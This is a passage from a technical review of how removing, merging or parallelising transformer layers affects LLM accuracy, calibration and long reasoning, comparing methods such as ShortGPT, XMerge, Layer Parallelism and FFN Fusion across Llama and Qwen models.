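| WinoGrande | 50 | 74.0 | 62.4 | 57.9 | 71.4 | 53.9 |
| Average of all eight tests | | 63.0 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 40.8 |

Excluding MMLU and CMMLU, average accuracy over the other six tests is 55.0% for Taylor, 53.5% for perplexity, 50.6% for removing the last layers and 46.2% for Block Influence. Removing the last layers gives the lowest HellaSwag accuracy of the four methods. This agrees with Gromov's sweeps, in which removing deep layers lowered HellaSwag accuracy immediately but barely affected MMLU.

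The format of the tests may explain this. The standard software scores MMLU and CMMLU by the probability of the letters A to D, and the other six tests by the probability of the options' wording. A shortened model could lose the link between an answer and its letter while still preferring a sensible sentence to a silly one. The Block Influence model fits this pattern, scoring 61% on ARC-Easy but only at chance on MMLU. Deleting the last layers seems to do the opposite, preserving the choice of letter but making the probabilities of ordinary text less precise. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, which Lu and colleagues did not set out to test.

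If it is right, a model can fall to chance on MMLU without having lost the knowledge. One of their results suggests this. The Taylor-cut Llama scored 28.6% after LoRA, but 62.8% when they trained the output matrix and the last three layers in full on the same instruction data. Two passes over general instructions could hardly teach a model 57 exam subjects, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the 24 remaining layers.

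Accuracy also depends on whether layers are removed one at a time or all at once. When Lu and colleagues applied the Taylor rule one layer at a time and trained the model after each deletion, MMLU accuracy ended at 26.1% instead of 62.8% with the second kind of training, but at about 46% instead of 28.6% with LoRA.

The number of layers Llama 3.1 8B can lose depends on how they are chosen and how the remaining model is trained. With 25% removed, it can be well short of its collapse point or well past it. Gromov's percentages apply to removing blocks of similar layers, healing the model with QLoRA on web text, and scoring it with five examples in the prompt. A different rule for removing layers will probably give a different threshold. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* tested two objectives for choosing layers and seven search algorithms on three model families. It also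 found that different objectives led to qualitatively different sets of deleted layers, and suggests that no universal ranking of layers may exist.

### Sweeps on newer models

Llama-2 and the first Qwen models date from 2023, and findings about them may not hold for newer models trained on far more data. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *XMerge*, ran ShortGPT as a baseline for their merging method on seven Llama and Qwen models released in 2024 and 2025. They deleted one, two or four layers without fine-tuning. Their main score, CORE, is an average over 22 tasks after subtracting the score expected from guessing, so zero means chance and the last column needs no further correction.

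| Model | Layers | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | Kept after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.366 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 0.111 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.373 | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.528 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.322 | 0.300 | 0.246 | 0.168 | 52% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 0.304 | 0.281 | 0.239 | 0.079 | 26% |
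| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.340 | 0.257 | 62% |

Removing four layers lowered Llama-3-8B's above-chance score by 6% and Qwen3-8B's by 38%, although Qwen3-8B has more layers. Gromov found a gap between the two families in 2023 models, and it persists here. Scores fell most in small models, as in the older sweeps, though four layers is a quarter of Llama-3.2-1B and only a ninth of Qwen3-8B.

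Part of the damage to the two smallest Qwen3 models came from losing their final layer. Pruning by Block Influence removed it, although Gromov and colleagues say never to drop that layer. Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity rose from 18.29 to 226. A rule against deleting the last layer would have avoided this.

MMLU is a weak test of most of these models, because without examples in the prompt only Llama-3-8B scored above 41% even with all its layers. Its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 42.7% after four layers were removed, so it kept about 82% of its original lead over guessing. Hu and Ramachandran removed at most four layers, so they did not reach the range where the accuracy of Gromov's Llama models dropped sharply.

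In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (June 2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues deleted up to 16 attention parts, one by one, from Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen3 models. They kept every feed-forward part, so no layer disappeared entirely, but the layers without attention had less to compute. They chose attention because earlier work had found that removing feed-forward parts hurt accuracy much more. In one earlier test, deleting four feed-forward parts took Mistral's MMLU score from above 60% to below 30%, while deleting 12 attention parts left it above 60%.

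Accuracy again dropped sharply once enough attention parts were removed. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3 8B scored 81.5% intact, 78.1% with 12 attention parts removed and 56.4% with 16 removed. Qwen3-8B declined sooner, from 83.5% intact to 77.8% with eight removed and 63.2% with 12. With up to eight removed, most accuracy losses across the eight datasets were under six points.

Accuracy on the sentiment tests rose and fell as layers were removed. Llama-3 8B scored 52.0% on a set of tweets when intact, 62.4% with eight layers removed and 39.8% with 12 removed. Tropeano and colleagues found that such swings were common on datasets with short labels and absent on those with longer ones. They suggest that small disturbances affect a choice more when it depends on a single token, because errors over several tokens partly average out. BoolQ, which has one-word answers, is an exception. Still, their explanation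 would also help explain why accuracy drops sharply on MMLU, where the answers are letters, but holds up on tests with longer answers.

### What a stable score can hide

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest. The model's confidence and the words in the question it relies on can both change while accuracy stays the same. Tropeano and colleagues measured both.

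For confidence they used expected calibration error. It sorts a model's answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave them, then compares that probability with the share of answers in the bin that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 78 right. Its calibration error is 0.02. After layers are removed, it gets the same 78 right but is 95% confident in every answer. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its calibration error rises to 0.17. Anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person would then send too few.

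As Tropeano and colleagues deleted more attention parts, calibration worsened in the Mistral and Llama models, sometimes much more than accuracy did. But in the Qwen3 models, calibration error shrank on the sentiment tests. The researchers think this may be because confidence and accuracy fell together, which narrows the gap between them without improving the model. Hu and Ramachandran also saw calibration worsen on MMLU after removing four whole layers from Llama-3-8B. All six methods they compared, including ShortGPT, raised the calibration error from the intact model's 0.125. The best method added 0.010, and one merging method added 0.110.

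The other measurement tests whether explanations of answers are faithful to the model. Tools such as LIME and Kernel SHAP produce these explanations by estimating how much each input word contributed to an answer. Tropeano and colleagues deleted the 10% to 50% of words with the highest estimates and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell, a measure they call comprehensiveness. A large fall means that the deleted words mattered.

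On BoolQ, deleting eight attention parts from Llama-2 7B lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 76.5%, which was not a statistically significant change, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112. In Llama-3 8B, a single deletion left accuracy at 82% and cut comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088, yet with four deletions comprehensiveness was back at 0.342. Such changes are hard to predict from the number of layers removed, and accuracy does not reliably indicate them. These figures should be read with caution because they come from 200 questions per dataset, and lower confidence by itself reduces comprehensiveness. On the question-answering sets, where accuracy declined more steadily, comprehensiveness also fell more gradually.

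## Merging layers, or running them in pairs

Deleting a layer loses everything it computed. Merging two layers, or running them in parallel, should keep more of that computation for the same reduction in effective depth. Running layers in pairs does better than deletion on most tests, at least in the upper half of the stack. Simple kinds of merging mostly do no better than deletion.

### Five ways to change a run of layers

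González and colleagues compared five ways of changing a stretch of consecutive layers in trained Llama models, measuring the perplexity after each change. The table shows what each change does to four consecutive layers a, b, c and d with input x.

| Change | What runs | Sequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | the same four layers in a random order | 4 |
| Drop | nothing; x goes straight to the next layer | 0 |
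| Merge | one layer whose weights are the average of the four | 1 |
| All in parallel | all four on x at once, with their contributions combined | 1 |
| Pairs | a and b on x at once, then c and d on the result | 2 |

Shuffling layers saves no time, but it helps test whether they can run side by side. If a model still works with its layers in the wrong order, those layers do not depend on the exact output of the layer before them, so they probably can. Averaging the layers' weights did no better than dropping the layers, even though it leaves one more layer to run. The team's method, Layer Parallelism, runs layers in pairs.

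### The term that pairing leaves out

Run in order, two neighbouring layers f and g add f(x) + g(x + f(x)) to their input x, whereas a pair adds f(x) + g(x). The pair therefore leaves out

missing term = g(x + f(x)) − g(x)

Running layers f and g in parallel on the same input x keeps f(x) and g(x) in full but loses the change that f's output would have made to g's output. If f(x) is small, this change is approximately J·f(x), where J is the matrix of g's derivatives at x.

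A toy example with single numbers shows how running two layers as a pair compares with deleting one or merging them. Suppose f adds 0.1 times its input, g adds 0.2 times its input, and x is 10. Run in order, f adds 1, then g receives 11 and adds 2.2, giving 13.2. Running them as a pair gives 10 + 1 + 2 = 13, only 0.2 less. Deleting f gives 12 and deleting g gives 11. A single merged layer with the average weight, 0.15, gives 11.5, halfway between the two deletions.

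The missing term should usually be smaller in later layers. Because g rescales its input, it responds mainly to the input's direction, and adding f's output changes that direction less in later layers, where the stream has a larger norm.

A small change in the hidden state's direction can still matter when g depends on f's exact output. If f identifies the country in a question and g looks up that country's capital, g can't find the capital without f's output.

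### Accuracy by effective depth

Perplexity was lowest when the last four layers of Llama 2 7B, or the last three of Llama 3.2 3B, still ran one after another, no matter how many layers before them ran in pairs. This fits the earlier evidence that the final layers function differently from the ones just below them.

González and colleagues therefore kept the end of the stretch fixed, moved its start two layers earlier at a time, and scored each version without fine-tuning on seven multiple-choice tests, with five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives results for three of the tests, from the 2025 version of the paper. In PIQA, the model picks the sensible one of two ways to do an everyday physical task. The "kept" columns show retention corrected for guessing, with chance at 25% for MMLU and HellaSwag and 50% for PIQA.

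| Model | Effective depth | MMLU | Kept | PIQA | Kept | HellaSwag | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 (intact) | 45.8% | | 80.1% | | 78.2% | |
| | 27 | 46.3% | 102% | 79.3% | 97% | 77.8% | 99% |
| | 26 | 45.9% | 100% | 79.3% | 97% | 77.5% | 99% |
| | 25 | 45.3% | 98% | 78.5% | 95% | 76.7% | 97% |
| | 24 | 40.8% | 76% | 78.5% | 95% | 75.8% | 95% |
| | 23 | 35.2% | 49% | 78.3% | 94% | 73.7% | 91% |
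| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 (intact) | 56.1% | | 79.9% | | 75.6% | |
| | 24 | 55.1% | 97% | 78.6% | 95% | 73.8% | 97% |
| | 23 | 54.8% | 96% | 77.5% | 92% | 73.0% | 95% |
| | 22 | 46.9% | 71% | 76.7% | 89% | 71.9% | 93% |
| | 21 | 38.9% | 45% | 75.2% | 84% | 68.5% | 86% |
| | 20 | 31.1% | 20% | 74.2% | 81% | 64.1% | 77% |

Llama 2 7B can run in 25 steps with almost no loss on MMLU, but at 23 steps it loses half of its lead over random guessing. It still keeps 77% of its raw accuracy at that depth, which makes the damage look much milder. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy drops in a similar way when it goes from 23 steps to 22.

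PIQA and HellaSwag decline slowly over the same range. At a depth of 20, the smaller model has lost four-fifths of its lead over guessing on MMLU but only about a fifth on the other two. As with some of the layer-selection rules that Lu and colleagues tested, the paired models may be losing the ability to match an answer to its letter before they lose the answer itself. MMLU questions may instead need more lookup steps. These scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and all seven tests are multiple choice.

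In both models, the steep fall begins soon after the paired stretch crosses the middle of the stack. The longest stretch without a large loss starts at layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 15 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, counting from zero. Starting it two layers earlier causes the first large loss. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half mostly combine information and later layers adjust the prediction, which would explain why the early layers cannot run side by side. But each extension also adds a pair, so the loss could also come from the number of pairs.

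Pairing also has to alter twice as many layers as dropping to save the same number of steps. Reaching a depth of 23 in Llama 2 7B means pairing 18 layers, down to layer 10, while dropping would remove only nine, which could all come from the upper part of the stack. In the sweeps by Gromov and colleagues, models in the Llama-2 family could lose nearly half their layers before MMLU accuracy collapsed, though those models had a short healing run. On MMLU alone, dropping late layers may be the better choice for this model. The HellaSwag results suggest the opposite, since accuracy fell with the first deletions, whereas saving nine steps by pairing lowered it by 4.5 points.

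In the final version of the paper, published in 2026, González and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.5% for Llama 2 7B. They add that light fine-tuning of the paired layers recovers part of what the models lose.

### Why averaged weights do no better than deletion

One problem with averaging, visible in the toy example, is that the merged layer contributes only about half as much as the two layers it replaces. Doubling the averaged weights would fix this in the toy example, where each layer is a single multiplication.

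A second problem with real layers is that their weights do not line up. A feed-forward part maps the token's vector to several thousand hidden units, then writes their values back to the stream. The order of the units is arbitrary, and nothing in training makes unit 7 of one layer do a similar job to unit 7 of the next.

Averaging the weights of two feed-forward parts can change the output even when both parts compute the same function. For example, two parts might each have two hidden units. In the first part, unit 1 copies the first entry of the vector and unit 2 copies the second. In the second part, the units' roles are swapped. Both parts turn the input (4, 0) into (4, 0). After averaging, each unit reads half of each entry, so both units have the value 2, and each writes half its value to each entry. The output is (2, 2).

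Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Layer as Puzzle Pieces*, cut Llama-2-7B to 23 layers with ShortGPT, then merged layers 19 and 20 by weighted averages at a range of ratios. They averaged the attention parts alone, the feed-forward parts alone, and the whole layers, keeping layer 20's version of whatever they did not average. Every mixture gave a higher perplexity than keeping layer 20 and deleting layer 19.

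They blame the feed-forward parts, and argue that the residual stream keeps the attention parts of neighbouring layers roughly aligned. Their result only partly supports this. Averaging just the attention parts also did worse than deletion, so rough alignment is evidently not enough to make averaging the better option.

### Four other merging rules

LaCo, short for layer collapse, is a 2024 method by Yang, Cao and Zhao (a different method from 2026 has the same name). It starts from one layer's weights and adds the differences between that layer and each of the layers above it that it absorbs. If θ stands for a layer's weights, then

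θ(merged) = θ(l) + [θ(l+1) − θ(l)] + … + [θ(l+m) − θ(l)]

With a single absorbed layer, the first layer's weights cancel out and the formula reduces to θ(l+1), so the "merge" in effect deletes layer l. The formula produces a mixture only when two or more layers are absorbed.

Sliding-window merging (SWM), presented by Ding and colleagues at AAAI 2026, selects a window of consecutive layers and combines their weights using an adjustable coefficient. With a coefficient of 1 and a window of two layers, this is the same as a single LaCo merge. When Hu and Ramachandran used each method to remove one layer from Llama-3-8B, both merged layers 10 and 11 and produced byte-identical models. The merged model scored 0.523 on CORE, their average over 22 tasks corrected for guessing, compared with 0.561 for the intact model and 0.555 after ShortGPT deleted one layer. On this model, both merging methods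 in effect deleted a layer, and chose it less well than ShortGPT did.

CoMe, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed at NeurIPS 2025, avoids blending weights. It keeps some channels from each layer and throws the rest away, where a channel is one column of a weight matrix and multiplies one input number. The procedure is:

1. Score every channel by the average size of its input times the sum of the absolute weights in its column. This estimates how much the output would change without it.
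2. Find the group of adjacent layers that together change the stream's direction least, using a version of Block Influence that compares the input of the first layer with the output of the last.
3. Give each layer in the group a share of the merged layer in proportion to its Block Influence raised to a power p, so that a larger p favours the layers that change the stream most.
4. Fill each share with that layer's highest-scoring channels, placed side by side.
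5. Repeat until the model is short enough.

If two layers have Block Influence 0.04 and 0.02 and p is 1, their shares are two-thirds and one-third. A merged matrix with six columns then takes the best four from the first layer and the best two from the second. Wang and colleagues tested the method against nine others on seven models and seven benchmarks. They found that concatenating channels gave over 2 points more average accuracy than averaging weights, and that Llama-2-7B kept 83% of its average accuracy with 30% of its parameters removed. The 83% is not corrected for chance, so part of it comes from guessing. CoMe also distills the model after merging, so it is hard to tell from the headline figures how well merging alone works.

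XMerge, by Hu and Ramachandran, trains the surviving layer instead of calculating its weights with a formula. For each adjacent pair, it records the vectors that go into the first layer and the vectors that come out of the second. It then keeps one of the two layers and adjusts all of its weights to make its output match the pair's:

minimise the average of | new layer(x) − output of the pair for x |²

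In the toy example, this would change the surviving weight to 0.32, which turns 10 into exactly 13.2. A real layer cannot reproduce two layers exactly, but it can get closer than either original layer did. The fit takes 300 steps on 128 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens (about 65,000 tokens), needs no labelled answers, and changes only one layer at a time. After each merge, the next fit uses the partly shortened model as its reference. Shortening a model this way takes minutes to 4.4 hours, compared with seconds to minutes for the formula-based methods.

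XMerge also changes how the layers are chosen. Because Block Influence ignores length, Hu and Ramachandran add a second score, the length of the layer's contribution divided by the length of its input. They put both scores on a common scale, take the higher one for each layer, and remove the layers where it is low. On five of their seven models, this combined rule selected the same layers as the length score alone. It mattered for Qwen3-1.7B, where it chose layers 11 to 14. The length score alone picked layers 3, 4, 5 and 7, and Block Influence alone picked the final layer, which sent perplexity above 50,000 even after the re-fit.

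### Six methods on the same seven models

Hu and Ramachandran ran all of these methods, plus ShortGPT and MKA, which merges the most similar adjacent layers near the top of the stack. They removed four layers from each model with each method and left out the training stages that CoMe and SWM normally add afterwards. The scores below are on CORE, and the bottom row shows the share of the intact model's score that each method kept, averaged over the seven models.

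| Model | Intact | ShortGPT (dropping) | LaCo | MKA | SWM | CoMe | XMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.366 | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.130 | 0.129 | −0.005 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.496 | 0.373 | 0.212 | 0.330 | 0.308 | 0.279 | 0.406 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.561 | 0.528 | 0.358 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.534 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.322 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.109 | 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.178 |
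| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.304 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.433 | 0.167 | 0.199 | 0.289 | 0.234 | 0.010 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.417 | 0.257 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.171 | 0.310 |
| Average kept | | 54% | 47% | 55% | 52% | 31% | 69% |

None of the four older merging methods clearly beat dropping. Their averages also make them look slightly better than they are, because ShortGPT deleted the final layer of the two smallest Qwen3 models. On the other five models, dropping kept 63% on average, SWM (the best of the older methods) kept 55%, and XMerge kept 72%.

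CoMe came last on five of the seven models, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues. Part of the explanation for Qwen2.5-0.5B is that CoMe merges attention in groups of heads, and that model has only two groups, so each merge takes all of its attention from one layer. Qwen3-8B does not have this problem and still dropped to 0.171. On Llama-3-8B, though, CoMe was the best of the older merging methods by a wide margin. The two papers used different models, tests and training stages, and nobody has yet worked out which difference matters most.

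Hu and Ramachandran resampled the 22 tasks to see how much of each margin could be due to chance in the choice of tasks. XMerge's lead over the best competitor held up on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. On the other four models the difference was within noise, including Qwen3-1.7B, where MKA scored higher. Hu and Ramachandran ran the compression only once per model, and XMerge's designers ran the competing methods themselves.

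With only one layer removed, XMerge and ShortGPT both kept about 94% of the intact score, so there is little reason to do XMerge's extra work. With four layers removed, XMerge's advantage comes mainly from re-fitting the neighbouring layers. On Llama-3.2-3B, deleting the layers XMerge selected gave a score of 0.344, worse than ShortGPT, and re-fitting the neighbours raised it to 0.406. On Qwen3-0.6B, with layers chosen by the length score alone, re-fitting raised the score from 0.136 to 0.184.

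Whether this counts as merging or as very local training is partly a matter of definition, but the other methods in the table took no gradient steps. When Hu and Ramachandran gave four of the shortened models the same amount of further training, the gap on Qwen3-8B nearly closed. SWM's own training stage distorts comparisons even more because it uses instruction data. It raised the shortened Qwen3-8B to as much as 0.490, above the intact model's 0.417. The extra points came from the instruction data, so they are not evidence of how well the layers were merged.

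The methods ranked very differently on perplexity than on accuracy. LaCo had the lowest perplexity of the five older methods on every model, although its accuracy was mostly poor. For Qwen3-8B, LaCo and MKA both scored 0.244 on CORE, but LaCo's perplexity was 11 and MKA's was 6,239, compared with 8.6 for the intact model. A model with a perplexity in the thousands cannot write usable text, but the CORE score doesn't show this because it mostly reflects how models rank or complete short answers. Anyone planning to use a merged model for writing should check both CORE and perplexity.

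### Fusing feed-forward parts

Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025), in *FFN Fusion*, combined merging with parallel running. They work at NVIDIA, whose Puzzle search shortens a trained model by removing or shrinking individual parts of layers. Puzzle removes many attention parts, which leaves long runs of layers that contain only a feed-forward part. FFN Fusion gives every feed-forward part in such a run the same input and adds up the results:

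x + FFN1(Norm(x)) + FFN2(Norm(x)) + …

This sum exactly equals the output of one wider feed-forward part that contains all the hidden units of the originals, side by side. In the two-unit example above, the fused part has four units and turns (4, 0) into (8, 0), the same total the two parts add when they receive the same input. The method doesn't blend units, so their order no longer matters. The only approximation is the term that pairing also leaves out, now across a longer run of layers. The fused part has as many weights as the originals combined, so the method saves sequential steps but no memory.

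The team tested it on a 49-billion-parameter model that Puzzle had made from Llama-3.1-70B. The model had two runs of layers without attention, 42–51 and 53–70. They left the last layer of each run unchanged and fused the other 26 in four increasingly aggressive steps, without training. In MT-Bench, the second test in the table, a strong model grades written answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10.

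| Version | Feed-forward layers | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fusion | 26 | 80.73 | 8.87 |
| Step 1 | 12 | 80.64 | 8.72 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 80.29 | 8.54 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 80.39 | 8.30 |
| Step 4 | 2 | 79.98 | 8.25 |
| Step 3 with distillation | 3 | 80.56 | 9.00 |

When Bercovich and colleagues replaced 26 sequential layers with two, MMLU fell by less than one point, while MT-Bench fell steadily, by 7% in total. When they also fused the last layer of each run, MMLU hardly changed, from 79.98 to 79.89, but MT-Bench fell from 8.25 to 7.30. MMLU alone would not have shown that those two layers should be left out of the fusion. They do not know why the final layer in a run is so sensitive.

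The same thing happened on a larger scale when 49 feed-forward layers were fused into four in a 253-billion-parameter model derived from Llama-3.1-405B. Fusion lowered MMLU from 84.23 to 82.76 and MT-Bench from 8.83 to 8.35, and distillation on tens of billions of tokens then raised both above their original scores.

Deleting feed-forward parts did more damage than fusing them. When Bercovich and colleagues compared the two on the 49B model at roughly equal speed, deleting the 20 least important parts lowered a combined MMLU and MT-Bench score by 8.7%, while fusing to three lowered it by 3.5%.

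They explain this with the same geometry that makes layers look removable. In the fused regions each contribution is small and nearly at right angles to the stream, so each part still receives roughly the same input as before fusion. Deleting a part loses its whole contribution, and twenty small contributions add up, whereas fusion loses only the effect of the contributions on each other.

Another of their experiments reversed the order of a run of feed-forward layers instead of fusing them, and the results support the idea that order barely matters there. For layers 42–49, the combined score was 83.52 reversed and 83.74 fused, compared with 84.71 for the intact model. The reversed and fused scores were similarly close for three other runs.

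### Running whole layers four at a time

Bercovich and colleagues also tried whole layers, attention included, which is closer to what González and colleagues did. To choose the layers, they measured how much each one depends on each earlier one. They deleted layer i and computed the cosine distance between layer j's resulting contribution and its normal one. For two neighbouring layers, this compares the direction of g(x) with that of g(x + f(x)), so it almost directly measures the term that pairing leaves out. In the 253B model before fusion, every later layer depended strongly on layers 0 and 5, while the layers without attention depended little on each other.

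In the 49B model, they looked for groups of four consecutive full layers with the weakest dependencies and ran each group as a single step, saving three steps per group. The "kept" column again corrects MMLU for guessing.

| Groups run in parallel | Steps saved | MMLU | Kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.73 | | 8.87 |
| 38–41 | 3 | 80.51 | 100% | 8.67 |
| and 71–74 | 6 | 80.04 | 99% | 8.67 |
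| and 32–35 | 9 | 77.86 | 95% | 8.20 |
| and 26–29 | 12 | 56.12 | 56% | 6.62 |

Performance held up well with two groups and fairly well with three. Adding a fourth removed nearly half of the model's lead over guessing on MMLU and lowered its MT-Bench score. That group was the lowest in the stack, well inside the first half, and had the strongest dependencies of the four by the team's own measure. Because the team chose groups greedily, the fourth was the least bad option left, so a different set of four would probably not have done much better.

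## Math and long reasoning after layers are removed

When Bercovich and colleagues fused feed-forward layers, MMLU scores barely changed, but grades for written answers fell. The gap between MMLU and math tests is much wider. With a quarter of its layers removed and no fine-tuning afterward, Llama 3.1 8B solves about 1% of GSM8K problems, down from 79%. Models that write long solutions to competition problems can lose most of their ability to solve them when only one or two layers are removed.

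### An early sign in Llama-2-70B

In 2024, Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B as they removed more and more of its layers. Its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from the first cut. Its score on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, stayed flat until many layers were gone, even when the model wrote out its reasoning. They concluded that the small errors of a shortened model do not build up over a long answer to a knowledge question.

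MMLU is a poor test for errors that build up, though. On GSM8K, Gromov and colleagues checked only the final number of one written solution per problem, so a single wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, whereas on MMLU faulty reasoning can still lead to the right letter. The intact model also scored lower on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, so damage to that reasoning would hardly show in the score. They do not specify whether they healed these models before the test, so the drop on GSM8K may already reflect some recovery from fine-tuning.

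### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed the middle of Llama-2-7B's stack in several ways without changing any weights. (They are a different group from the Sun team that named the curse of depth.) They ran the first and last few layers as normal and did one of the following to those in between:

- skipped them;
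- ran them in reverse order;
- ran them in a random order, averaged over ten shuffles;
- gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs;
- replaced every one of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Each version of the model was tested on GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the word-prediction test LAMBADA, and the results were rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

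Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did far more damage than removing them, and more than any other change. The middle layers therefore perform different functions, even though their outputs look alike. Under the other changes, scores mostly fell gradually, with GSM8K and ARC falling fastest in most cases. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores fell gradually on every test except GSM8K.

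Reversing the layer order is the most informative of these experiments because all 32 layers still run with their own weights, and only their inputs differ from those they were trained on. Sun and colleagues conclude that math and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks that require only a sense of what is plausible. Layer Parallelism removes this same dependence when it leaves out the effect of one layer's output on the next.

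Their parallel result is harder to interpret. The average of M layer outputs is

x + (1/M) · [f_1(x) + f_2(x) + … + f_M(x)]

Averaging the outputs of 16 parallel layers shrinks each layer's contribution to a sixteenth of its normal size, whereas Layer Parallelism adds the contributions in full. Sun and colleagues found that feeding the averaged output back through the same layers several times improved the scores, and that the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They had wondered whether some layers contribute only after others have, which could explain this pattern. Restoring the lost size would also produce it, so the parallel test does not separate the effect of layer order from the effect of shrinking.

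The rescaling also exaggerates the GSM8K curve somewhat. An older base model like Llama-2-7B solves only a minority of these problems even with all its layers, so a few extra failures remove a large share of its score.

### Long reasoning with one or two layers missing

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and accuracy on hard problems rises as the model gets more tokens or more attempts. This gain is called test-time scaling. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, measured what happens to it when layers disappear. (This is not the Wang team that proposed CoMe.)

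The experiments used two reasoning models. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and an optional thinking mode. s1.1-7B has 28 layers and is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. ShortGPT, LaCo and reverse-order deletion, none of which needs training, were each used to remove one layer, then two, from both models. Reverse-order deletion works from the top down but keeps the final layer. For LaCo, the table lists the layers that were merged into another layer.

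| Model | ShortGPT | Reverse order | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20, then 17 | 34, then 33 | 34, then 29 |
| s1.1-7B | 16, then 17 | 26, then 25 | 22, then 18 |

Each LaCo merge in the table joins only two layers, which amounts to deleting one of them, so the three methods differ only in which layers they remove.

Wang and colleagues tested on MATH500, AIME24 (the 30 problems of the 2024 contest) and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For sequential scaling, they allowed the model 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens and averaged three runs with random sampling. For parallel scaling, they drew up to 16 independent solutions per problem and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k solutions is correct. A stronger model, GLM-4.5-Flash, judged the answers because string matching can miss a correct answer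 written in an unexpected form.

AIME24 is a very small test, with each problem worth 3.3 points. For a model that solves about half the problems, random sampling alone can move an average of three runs by about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points between two versions is weak evidence of a real difference. The drops that matter here are larger.

The clearest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who used ShortGPT to delete layers from Qwen3-8B. MMLU accuracy declined gradually as they deleted more layers, but AIME24 accuracy collapsed after the first deletion and was close to zero once about 10% of the layers (three or four) were gone. The gradual MMLU decline is weak evidence that the model held up overall, since Qwen3-8B lost 38% of its above-chance CORE score when Hu and Ramachandran deleted four layers with the same method.

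Removing one layer from s1.1-7B substantially weakened sequential scaling under all three methods. With two layers removed, accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond stayed flat or fell as the thinking-token budget grew, and accuracy on AIME24 dropped close to zero. Removing two of 28 layers would make the model at most 8% faster, so it is a very poor trade for anyone who wants long reasoning.

Qwen3-8B held up better. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues report that it largely kept its scaling after losing one layer, and that it came close to the intact model or slightly passed it on GPQA Diamond. Its scaling collapsed after it lost two layers. These results seem inconsistent with their introduction, which describes a collapse on AIME24 after a single deletion. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. The introduction describes ShortGPT, which removed layer 20 from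 the middle of the stack, while the better results come from reverse order and LaCo, which both acted on the top of the stack.

Parallel scaling gave a stranger result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a problem 10% of the time gets it at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time. On AIME24, ShortGPT and reverse-order deletion severely damaged this ability in s1.1-7B. The version that LaCo had shortened by two layers held up, and in some cases beat both the one-layer version and the intact model. Wang and colleagues suggest that merging may be a promising way to preserve parallel scaling.

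A test of one model on 30 problems is weak evidence for that conclusion. LaCo's merges were effectively deletions, so its advantage, if it is real, comes from which layers it chose. With 16 attempts per problem, pass@k also counts a problem as solved when 15 of the answers are wrong, so the score greatly overstates the model's usefulness to someone who can't check the answers.

### Choosing the layers with math text

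Wang and colleagues also measured Block Influence on MATH500 and AIME24 problems, instead of the usual general prose, to see whether ShortGPT would pick different layers. For Llama 3.1 8B it picked nearly the same ones every time, starting with layer 25. For the two reasoning models the order changed a good deal:

| Model | Text | First five layers to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Books | 20, 17, 21, 18, 2 |
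| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME24 | 2, 3, 1, 20, 17 |
| s1.1-7B | Books | 16, 17, 15, 14, 18 |
| s1.1-7B | MATH500 | 2, 16, 15, 5, 17 |
| s1.1-7B | AIME24 | 16, 2, 15, 17, 14 |

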